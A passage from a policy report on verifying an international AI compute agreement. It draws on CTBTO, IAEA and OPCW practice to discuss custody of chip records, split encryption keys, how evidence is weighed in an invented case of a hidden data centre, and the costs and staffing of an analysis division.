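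Inspectors could do some of the job while engineers work on these devices. *Mechanisms* notes that they could start counting declared chips and installing cameras immediately, with no new technology, if states let them into the data centres.

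## Who holds hardware data and who may see it

An inspectorate has to store signed records from chips and power meters somewhere, and whoever has custody of them can hide, leak or delete them. Custody means physical and legal control over the stored data, including the keys that unlock it. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests gives all its data to every member state, while nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors share much less. An AI inspectorate would need elements of both policies.

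### Stations that belong to their hosts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation meant to verify it, has already built most of its monitoring network. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities (CTBTO 2026).

The treaty (CTBTO, 2023) provides for 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity, 60 that record sound too low for people to hear, and 11 that record sound in the oceans. The other 16 facilities are laboratories. The host states own and operate the facilities under the authority of the organisation's staff, who may visit to check the equipment. The organisation pays to build and run most of the stations.

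Each station signs its data, as an AI chip would sign its records. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from the American laboratory Sandia, recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many members, all of whom can then check the data. Station operators learn to generate the keys themselves in courses such as the one described in CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

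An operator who worked for the host state might therefore be able to sign false data. But stations in neighbouring countries record the same earthquakes and explosions, so their data would probably reveal the forgery. No comparable outside source records an AI chip's activity, so an inspectorate would want a separate power meter.

The signed data travel to Vienna over a dedicated network of satellite and ground links designed to deliver them within seconds. Software then picks out signals and works out which ones, from different stations, belong to the same event, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours. Analysts then correct the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within about two days. Evidence of radioactivity can take weeks to arrive because the wind has to carry it to a station.

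Member states can also obtain all the raw data, which the CTBTO describes as belonging to them. Governments with their own seismologists can repeat the entire analysis, and those without can ask the staff in Vienna to study an event, though every other member may see the result.

The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to states, so the data centre does not announce that a state has tested a bomb. One likely reason is that seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot show whether it was nuclear. Governments may also have been reluctant to let international staff accuse a state. The staff still apply agreed criteria to mark and screen out events that look natural or like non-nuclear human activity.

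### North Korea's test of September 2017

The network detected an event in North Korea at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) says 36 seismic stations contributed to the first detection, with an estimated magnitude of 5.8. Analysts later raised the estimate to 6.1. Member states received the data at once and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. They also received an immediate technical briefing, according to CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017).

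The reviewed bulletin followed on 5 September. It used signals from 131 seismic stations and placed the event within an area of 109 square kilometres at North Korea's known test site. If the treaty had been in force, that area would have been small enough for an on-site inspection, which the treaty limits to 1,000 square kilometres.

The CTBTO found the signals from North Korea's 2017 test consistent with a man-made explosion, but said it could call the explosion nuclear only if a station detected radioactivity, and none did. Radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground explosion, had reached stations in Japan and Russia after North Korea's 2013 test, but only about 55 days later. By April 2018 the CTBTO saw very little chance of detecting any from the 2017 test.

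By its own technical standard, the organisation therefore never confirmed a nuclear test. Its head still condemned the "announced nuclear test", relying on North Korea's statement. Governments could combine that statement with the seismic data and their own intelligence, and few had reason to doubt that the test was nuclear.

A harder case to judge arose in February 2026, when American officials accused China of having carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. One of them put its magnitude at 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO said that both were far below the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which it could identify a nuclear test, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. Other governments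 could check the American claim against the same recordings, but the signals were too weak to settle it.

Hosts can also stop sending data. On 8 August 2019 an accident at a Russian military test site raised concerns about radiation. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb 2019) reports that some of the seven radiation detectors Russia hosted for the network stopped transmitting after the accident. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that handing over the data was "entirely voluntary". A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty was not fully in effect. An AI agreement that let states run the monitoring equipment would need to make transmission compulsory from the first day and treat any unexplained interruption as a reason to inspect.

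### How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets

The IAEA shares less because its inspectors enter buildings and see how they work. Its statute, quoted in a circular that the IAEA distributed in 2021, forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information". A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule also lets American nuclear companies request special treatment for a sensitive document if they give their reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

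The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states do not make or keep chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a state mark information about itself as confidential. Staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they must store it, where possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Inspectors may not record things they happen to notice that are unrelated to chemical weapons.

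The OPCW, however, routinely shares each state's declarations with the other member states, along with general reports on the results of verification. The details of inspections are more restricted. Some documents may stay with the inspected state's own authority, and plans or photographs that inspectors need only at one plant may be kept locked there.

Each policy suits the information it covers. Seismic recordings reveal little about a host's factories, so sharing them carries little risk and lets a suspicious government check the analysis done in Vienna. A photograph of a production line could help a competitor or a weapons maker, and companies would resist letting inspectors take one if it had to be sent to every government. But governments that cannot see the photograph have to trust the people who interpreted it.

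### What AI hardware records would give away

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), proposes an AI body organised like the OPCW, with a monitoring network inspired by the CTBTO's. The network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and voluntary reports from companies. The proposal does not settle who would hold these data. Its two models conflict, since the CTBTO shares its raw data with every member and the OPCW tries to collect as little confidential information as possible.

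AI records are more like the OPCW's inspection files than seismic recordings. A competitor who knew when a company's chips were busy could tell when the company started training its next model. A fingerprint of the program might reveal a new training method. A sudden rise in computing by a defence contractor could point to a military project. An attacker with a list of addresses and the load at each one would know which data centre to bomb or sabotage.

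The inspectorate could share totals instead. Every member might receive the number of chips each state declared, the number inspectors verified, the gap between the two, and the hours of computing that nobody could check. Members could repeat the final calculation, but they could not tell whether the raw records supported the totals. A panel of experts from rival states could test this by recalculating a random sample in a closed room.

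Even totals can reveal a company's secrets. A government that learns the total for a country's ten AI companies, and then the total for nine of them, can subtract to find the tenth company's figure. The inspectorate would have to refuse to answer such combinations of questions or to release any total that mostly reflected one company.

Storage would not be much of an obstacle. If 20 million chips each sent a one-kilobyte record every hour, the inspectorate would receive 480 gigabytes a day. That is about 16 times the traffic on the test-ban network, but a year's records would total only 175 terabytes.

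### Three ways to keep the records

The simplest arrangement is for the inspectorate to keep all the records and keys at its headquarters. Its analysts could work quickly, and an accused state could not cut off their access. But a single break-in or dishonest administrator could expose every member's secrets, and large states might refuse to send their records at all.

The records could instead stay in the host state, on a server in a sealed room. Each day the server would send the inspectorate a fingerprint of the new records, a short number calculated from their contents. When analysts later opened the records, they could calculate the fingerprint again, and a mismatch would show that the records had changed. States would probably accept this more readily, and the OPCW's locked files at chemical plants are a precedent. But the fingerprint could not restore a deleted record, and a state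 under suspicion could refuse to open the room, as North Korea refused to open its suspected waste sites.

With split keys, the inspectorate would encrypt the records and divide the key among several parties. Suppose the key is the number 42. A computer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, say 7, at each step. It gives one party the line's height after one step (49), another the height after two steps (56), and a third the height after three (63). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and follow it back to 42. One party alone cannot, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one party's number reveals nothing about the key.

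With a curve instead of a line, the system can require any three of five parties to cooperate. For example, each party might have a 10% chance of misusing its share and a separate 10% chance of refusing to help when it should.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is misused | Chance that refusals block access |
|---|---|---|
| One party holds the key | 10% | 10% |
| All five parties must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
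| Any three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures hold only if the parties act independently. If three of the five were close allies, they could open the records together or block the other two from doing so, so no alliance should hold three shares. The shares might go to the inspectorate, the state concerned, a state from a rival bloc, a neutral state and a court.

Even with split keys, the inspectorate must decide where to store the encrypted records. The best compromise is probably to keep one copy at headquarters and another in a second country, with the keys split so that neither building's owner can read the records alone. Software could calculate the daily totals before the records are encrypted, so the five parties would not have to meet every morning. Everyone would need to be confident that the software keeps no copy of the unencrypted records, so rival states should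 be able to inspect it.

### When to open the raw data

The inspectorate's analysts should be able to query only the raw records relevant to a named case. The state concerned could always see its own records. Other governments could submit questions and receive totals.

Someone also has to decide when suspicion justifies a closer look. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically because, they argue, states have tended not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. A gap in the chip balance, a data centre that had stopped reporting, or enough unverified computing for a forbidden training run could likewise trigger access to records.

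Automatic triggers would also flag innocent companies. If the inspectorate checked 100 companies every month and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm on each check, it would open the records of honest companies about 60 times a year. Lowering the risk to 0.1% would reduce this to about once a year, but a gap would have to be nearly twice as large to raise an alarm. A two-step rule would limit the damage. A small gap would let the inspectorate's own analysts see one company's records for the disputed month, and only a large or unexplained gap would bring in reviewers from other states.

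Some records need to be kept longer than others. The CTBTO has kept its data for more than two decades. An AI inspectorate would need to keep its lists of chips for at least the six years that a chip may last, and preferably much longer, because old records can become evidence, as Syria's barite purchases from 2002 to 2006 did in 2011. Detailed usage records are more sensitive and would probably lose much of their value sooner, so the inspectorate could delete them after perhaps three years unless a case was open.

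A log should record who made each query, what they saw and why they asked. If each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without being detected. An outside auditor should receive a copy of each entry immediately, so that the inspectorate's managers cannot rewrite the whole log unnoticed. The state concerned also has a right to know who has read its records, but a prompt copy of the log would warn a violator which data centre was under suspicion. Giving the state its copy several months later would protect most investigations.

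### After a leak or a withdrawal

The OPCW's annex requires the organisation's head to investigate when a state alleges a breach or there are enough signs of one. The head can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secret was leaked could not expect compensation from it. AI companies with billions of dollars at stake may want an insurance fund before they agree to detailed reporting.

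After a leak, the inspectorate would have to replace any exposed keys, tell the affected state what had leaked and cut off the account used. None of this would make the information secret again, so the best protection is to collect less. If the inspectorate only needs to know that a data centre stayed under a limit, it need not record the name of every program that ran there.

Under a policy like the CTBTO's, a state that left the agreement would keep any data from other states that it had already downloaded. If the records were stored in its own territory, it could also take the evidence of its past behaviour. The agreement should say that the inspectorate keeps existing records for a fixed period after a state leaves and may finish any open case. The departing state would lose its share of the split keys, and the remaining states would need to re-encrypt the records with new keys in case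 it had kept a copy of its share.

### Courts, cloud companies and borrowed staff

The country that houses an inspectorate's archive could try to obtain it through its police or courts. The test-ban treaty promises the CTBTO the privileges and immunities it needs for its work, but leaves the details to agreements with individual states, including the one that hosts its headquarters. An AI agreement should state that no government may search the inspectorate's premises or seize its archives. That protection should also cover backup sites and sealed servers inside data centres. Otherwise a court could order a local company to open one of those servers.

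A cloud company has no such immunity and must obey the government of the country where it is based. The International Criminal Court's experience shows the risk, although people disagree about what happened. On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. *Life under sanctions* (2026) recounts an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

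Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, the company said it had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reported a different version, in which Microsoft argued that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that it was still disputed who had disconnected the account.

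Both versions may be partly true, because Khan could have lost one email account while the court kept the rest of its service. Either way, the prosecutor of an international court had to change his email provider after an American sanctions order. An inspectorate that investigated the United States could face similar pressure. Encrypting its records with its own keys would stop a cloud company from reading them, but not from cutting off access. The inspectorate should therefore keep its main archive on its own servers and use cloud companies only for spare copies or work that could be interrupted without serious harm.

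The inspectorate would also need rules for its staff. The test-ban treaty forbids staff of its organisation to take instructions from any government. OPCW staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the organisation notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. But UNSCOM's staff had also promised secrecy, and a good deal of its confidential information still reached their governments.

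An AI inspectorate would find it harder to avoid borrowing experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments or companies could offer to lend engineers and pay the difference. The inspectorate could let these engineers help write software that it tested on invented data, but it should keep them away from raw records, because an engineer who will soon return to a competitor can benefit from having read a file even without taking a copy.

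### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

In June 2025 Iran said it had obtained secret Israeli documents showing that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, had worked with Israel. According to Fair Observer, Iran claimed he had given Israeli intelligence the names of Iranian scientists and details of Iran's nuclear research sites. An Iranian outlet published the first batch of documents the night before Israel began bombing Iran. If the claim were true, confidential safeguards information might have helped Israel choose its targets.

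The published documents did not support such a serious charge. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described them as mainly the correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and said they did not appear to deal directly with Grossi. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no apparent concrete evidence in them. The Jerusalem Post saw the release as an attempt to discredit Grossi when Iran faced likely condemnation by the Board. All three publications are Israeli and have reason to doubt Iran, but it was up to Iran to produce better evidence.

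The agency had itself accused Iran a few days earlier, telling member states in a report on 31 May that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents. Grossi said this had happened several years before and was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. The agency's legal immunity evidently did not stop Iran from obtaining its files.

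An inspectorate would have trouble disproving a charge like Iran's after the event. If an outside auditor already held a log of every query, the auditor could check whether and when anyone had looked up the scientists' names. The log would not record what officials told diplomats in conversation.

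## Combining the evidence into a finding

An AI inspectorate might hold a satellite image of a warehouse with more cooling than a warehouse needs, a record of a server delivery and a list of chips that have stopped reporting. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the inspectorate has to judge how much they prove together. The IAEA has made such judgements about whole countries since the 1990s, and an AI body could adapt its procedure.

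### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The IAEA has a separate group in Vienna to evaluate each state with a safeguards agreement, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). A country officer from one of the inspection divisions leads each group, and its members know the kinds of nuclear plant the state has.

The group starts with the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. According to *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, a route is plausible if the state has the technical ability to obtain one significant quantity within five years. A route can combine five kinds of step: producing unrefined uranium or thorium at home, diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, running an undeclared one, and importing material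 secretly. Because the group does not judge whether the government wants a bomb, there may be more routes to cover in a peaceful country with a large nuclear industry than in a hostile one with no reactors.

The group then looks for indicators of each step, which the agency's catalogue grades as strong, medium or weak. A strong indicator always accompanies the activity and never appears without it. A medium indicator always accompanies the activity but can have other causes, so the group learns more from its absence than from its presence. A weak indicator may have nothing to do with the activity.

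Most of the group's information comes from the state's own reports and from the agency's inspections and measurements. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 nuclear accounting entries a year, but only about 150 reports of refused purchase enquiries. Tips and other third-party information made up a very small part of the total, and some had turned out not to be credible.

Staff check all these sources against each other for contradictions. For example, radiotherapy machines may contain depleted uranium as shielding, so staff compare the amount a state declares with a directory of radiotherapy centres. If an environmental sample contradicts a declaration, they check whether somebody mislabelled or contaminated the sample.

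When a contradiction remains, the agency first asks the state about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can request access. The group records its findings in a report, which a division director, a departmental committee and a separate quality-control section review. The committee recommends a conclusion to the head of the agency, who reports to the Board once a year. Urgent cases go faster. In February 2026 the IAEA sent a separate report on Iran to the Board and the Security Council at the same time.

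These reviews can catch poor reasoning, but the reviewers all work for the same agency and mostly rely on the same file. If the file lists one tip as two sources, every reviewer could miss the error.

When the agency described this approach to the Board in 2013, the response was "decidedly vitriolic", according to Rockwood, and some members also questioned safeguards measures that dated from the early 1990s. A year later, the agency responded with an exhaustive list of six factors that could lead it to treat one state differently from another, such as the type of agreement and the state's cooperation. An AI agreement could avoid some of this dispute by listing the permitted factors from the start.

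### What carries over to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in State evaluation. The paper, published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, considers how hard each tool would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. It discusses three tools in detail.

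Krawec rates an open-source database like the IAEA's as highly feasible. Each IAEA analyst spends only five minutes to an hour a day maintaining the agency's database, and researchers could build a public version for AI without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and they could add reports of misuse, but only if they chose to. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because it would need an authority with the power to demand it.

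These ratings measure how easily somebody could start using a tool. If the tools were ranked by how much they could prove, the inventory would probably come first. The IAEA uses open sources mainly to check declarations and inspection results, so an AI body with only the database would have nothing to check. Krawec accepts that the database would be incomplete and recommends comparing three streams of information: open sources, voluntary disclosures, and outside checks such as inspections or compute monitoring.

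This habit of comparison carries over well to AI verification, but the IAEA's measuring tools mostly do not, as Krawec acknowledges, because many of them measure nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, but no instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

The analysis of routes also carries over to AI. A state could make chips at home, smuggle them in, remove them from a declared data centre, build a secret data centre or use a declared one for a forbidden training run. It could also rent computing power abroad, which has no close nuclear equivalent. The five-year horizon would need to change, because a forbidden training run could take only days once a state had the chips. An evaluation group would therefore have to concentrate on how the state might get them.

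### A building on an industrial estate

In this invented case, a government tells the inspectorate that its neighbour has hidden several thousand AI chips in a particular building on an industrial estate. One in 100 similar tips has led to an undeclared data centre, so the odds of finding one here start at 1 to 99.

The inspectorate buys a satellite image, which shows new chillers and a larger substation. When its analysts practised on known buildings, they saw this pattern at 50% of data centres of this size but at only 10% of other industrial buildings. The pattern is therefore five times as likely if the suspicion is true, and the odds rise to 5 to 99.

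A trade analyst finds a record of servers delivered to a company on the estate. Such a record is four times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. Finally, several thousand chips registered to a local distributor have stopped reporting. Chips also stop reporting when they break or sit in storage, so this raises the odds only threefold.

| Evidence | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability |
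|---|---|---|---|
| The tip alone | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Satellite image | 5 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| Trade record | 4 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Missing hardware reports | 3 | 60 to 99 | 38% |

The analysts may multiply the factors only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The trade record came from a news article, and the analysts now learn that the journalist got it from the government that sent the tip. The starting odds already take the tip into account, so the record adds nothing. Without the record, the odds are 15 to 99, or about 13%. If the exporting country's customs office confirmed that a delivery took place but not what was in it, the analysts might give the record a factor of 2, which would bring the probability to 23%.

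The satellite image still counts even though the tip prompted the search, because the government did not supply the image or influence how the analysts read it. But the factor of 5 applies only because the tip named one building. On an estate of 40 ordinary buildings, about four would show the same pattern, so picking out the most suspicious one would provide very little evidence.

All these factors are uncertain. Halving each of the three in the table would lower the result from 38% to 7%, and doubling each would raise it to 83%. The calculation is still useful because colleagues can see which factor they disagree about.

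### Why ask for an inspection

At 13%, about seven of every eight such buildings would have an innocent use, so an accusation would probably be false, and it would damage both the accused state and the inspectorate. Even at 38%, most accusations would be false.

An inspection request is a much smaller step. If inspectors visited eight such buildings, they would expect to find about one secret data centre, and the other seven owners would each lose perhaps a day. The request makes sense if missing a real site would do more than about seven times as much harm as an unnecessary visit. That seems a reasonable judgement, because a few thousand hidden chips could be used to break the agreement within days.

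The inspectorate should put its questions to the state first, as the IAEA does. Suppose the government answers that the building is a cold store for fish. That would explain the chillers and the substation, and analysts could check this by looking for refrigerated lorries in older images. Inspectors could ask for electricity bills, but they would learn more by going inside the building.

To go from 13% sure to 95% sure before it accused anyone, the inspectorate would need new evidence about 125 times as likely if the suspicion were true as if it were false. Racks of undeclared chips would easily meet that standard, but another satellite image would not. A refusal to admit inspectors would also fall short, because innocent companies have secrets to protect too. If guilty states refused three times as often as innocent ones, a refusal would raise the probability only to 31%. If the agreement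 required access, the inspectorate could still report the refusal itself as a breach.

### Rules for handling a tip

The inspectorate nearly counted one government's information twice, so it should record where each item came from, how the supplier learned it and who else received it. If the supplier will not say, analysts should treat everything from that government and its close intelligence partners as a single source. Over time, these records would also show how often each government's tips had been right, which would give analysts better starting odds for a new tip than a guess would.

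Analysts should work without knowing the expected answer. A colleague could send the image analyst pictures of ten buildings, including the suspected one, and ask what each is for. An analyst who was guessing would pick out the suspected building one time in ten. The nine extra images would cost about $9,000, at the $1,000 per image assumed for the survey of China. Ordering them would also stop the satellite company from learning which building mattered.

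This rule conflicts with joint analysis, which the IAEA encourages because a group can notice connections that one specialist would miss. The inspectorate can follow the rule and still analyse jointly if each analyst submits a written judgement before the group discusses the tip. Nobody should change that judgement afterwards, though the analyst can add a second one.

Before reporting anything, the group should remove every item that derives from the tip and see what is left. Here, it would still have the satellite image and the missing hardware reports, which the inspectorate could publish as its own evidence. But the 13% probability still depends on the tip, because the tip singled out this building. Without the tip, if the building were one of 10,000 that might hide a data centre, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.15%.

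The inspectorate should therefore disclose that a government supplied the lead, even if it cannot name the government, and should not present its own evidence as the whole case. An inspection would remove this problem, because what the inspectors saw inside would support a finding even if the tip had been a lucky guess.

### An analysis division and its cost

An AI inspectorate would need people to balance chip accounts, read images, trace purchases and examine hardware records. It would also need a group for each important country that would combine the results, and reviewers who had not worked on the case. The figures below are rough assumptions.

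| Team | Main skills | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip accounts | Accounting, statistics, chip manufacturing | 12–20 |
| Satellite images | Image analysis, power and cooling engineering | 12–20 |
| Open sources and trade | Customs investigation, company records, Chinese and other languages | 14–24 |
| Hardware records | Data engineering, cryptography, chip security | 12–22 |
| Country evaluation and review | Leading a case, probability, managing tip records | 10–14 |
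| Total | | 60–100 |

Twelve image analysts could keep up with monitoring, but the first survey of China alone would take them about 19 months. Twenty analysts could finish it in just under a year.

In the pandemic year, the IAEA's safeguards department spent about €207,000 per member of staff. That includes equipment and inspectors' travel, so it is probably high for desk staff. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €18.2 million to safeguards information technology in 2026 and lists another €7.8 million of work that the regular budget does not cover. For computing, the low estimate below uses half the €18.2 million, and the high estimate uses the full €26 million. The high estimate also adds €400,000 for each of ten hardware engineers, because leading AI companies pay far more than international organisations.

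| Yearly cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | €12.4 million | €20.7 million |
| Extra pay for ten engineers | none | €4.0 million |
| Satellite images (3,000 or 8,000 at €1,000) | €3.0 million | €8.0 million |
| Secure computing | €9.1 million | €26.0 million |
| Total | €24.5 million | €58.7 million |

The IAEA's spending suggests that this range is realistic. Its 2026 budget provides €14.4 million for information analysis, including €4.5 million for collecting and analysing open sources and €2.9 million for a project that covers satellite images and advanced nuclear technology. Adding the unfunded work and all safeguards computing brings the total to about €45.6 million.

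The estimate leaves out inspectors and the development of secure chips and sensors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no agreement on what such hardware would cost. Optimistic experts thought tens of millions of dollars and two years might be enough to reach large-scale production, while the most pessimistic thought the task impossible.

### Would powerful states pay for it?

The IAEA's finances give good reason for doubt. For 2026 and 2027, its members agreed to a regular budget €51 million smaller than the agency had proposed, with no increase for inflation. The verification programme has €171.4 million for 2026, and another €40.2 million of its planned work has no regular funding. Some members also pay late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU said that €124.2 million in regular contributions was outstanding, equal to nearly a third of that year's total.

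Even the high estimate for the AI division is small by industry standards, though. That amount would buy fewer than 2,000 AI chips at $40,000 each. Powerful states also have a reason to pay, because they cannot easily use their own intelligence to convince governments that distrust them. The United States had this problem in 2003, when it showed the Security Council satellite images of Iraq.

The agreement could fund the division through a yearly fee of €3 on each of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, which would raise about €61 million. But a government could tell its companies not to pay. If the United States did so and its share of the chips resembled its 72% share of recently added computing power, only about €17 million would remain, less than the low estimate. The inspectorate should therefore build a reserve to cover at least a year's work. The inspectorate could not survive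 a permanent boycott by the largest chip owner, but such a boycott would probably end the agreement anyway.

### Analysts with old loyalties

People who understand AI chips have often worked for the companies that design or use them, and people who can recognise deception have often worked for intelligence services. UNSCOM's experience shows that such staff may keep passing information to their governments. The IAEA makes its staff sign a confidentiality undertaking when they join and again when they leave, but people who sign may still be loyal to a former employer or their government.

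The inspectorate could avoid some of the risk by recruiting people who have never worked for an AI company, such as customs officers who can trace shipments and power engineers who can recognise cooling equipment. But excluding former intelligence officers altogether would be unwise. Renda and colleagues list ways a state can mislead analysts, including cover stories, purchases through several middlemen and secret equipment hidden among legitimate orders. Someone who has seen these methods before is more likely to notice them.

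No analyst should judge a former employer or home country alone. Two analysts from rival states could interpret the same image separately, and either could send a written dissent to the reviewers. This would make it hard for one analyst to invent a violation, because the other would ask for the evidence.

A disloyal analyst can leave a real site off the list more easily than add a false one, since nobody asks for evidence about a building that isn't listed. To detect this, the inspectorate could hide known data centres among each analyst's routine tasks. Suppose an analyst found 18 of 20 test sites in most countries but only 9 of 20 in one. The cause might be unfamiliar architecture or poor images rather than disloyalty, but a colleague should search that country again.
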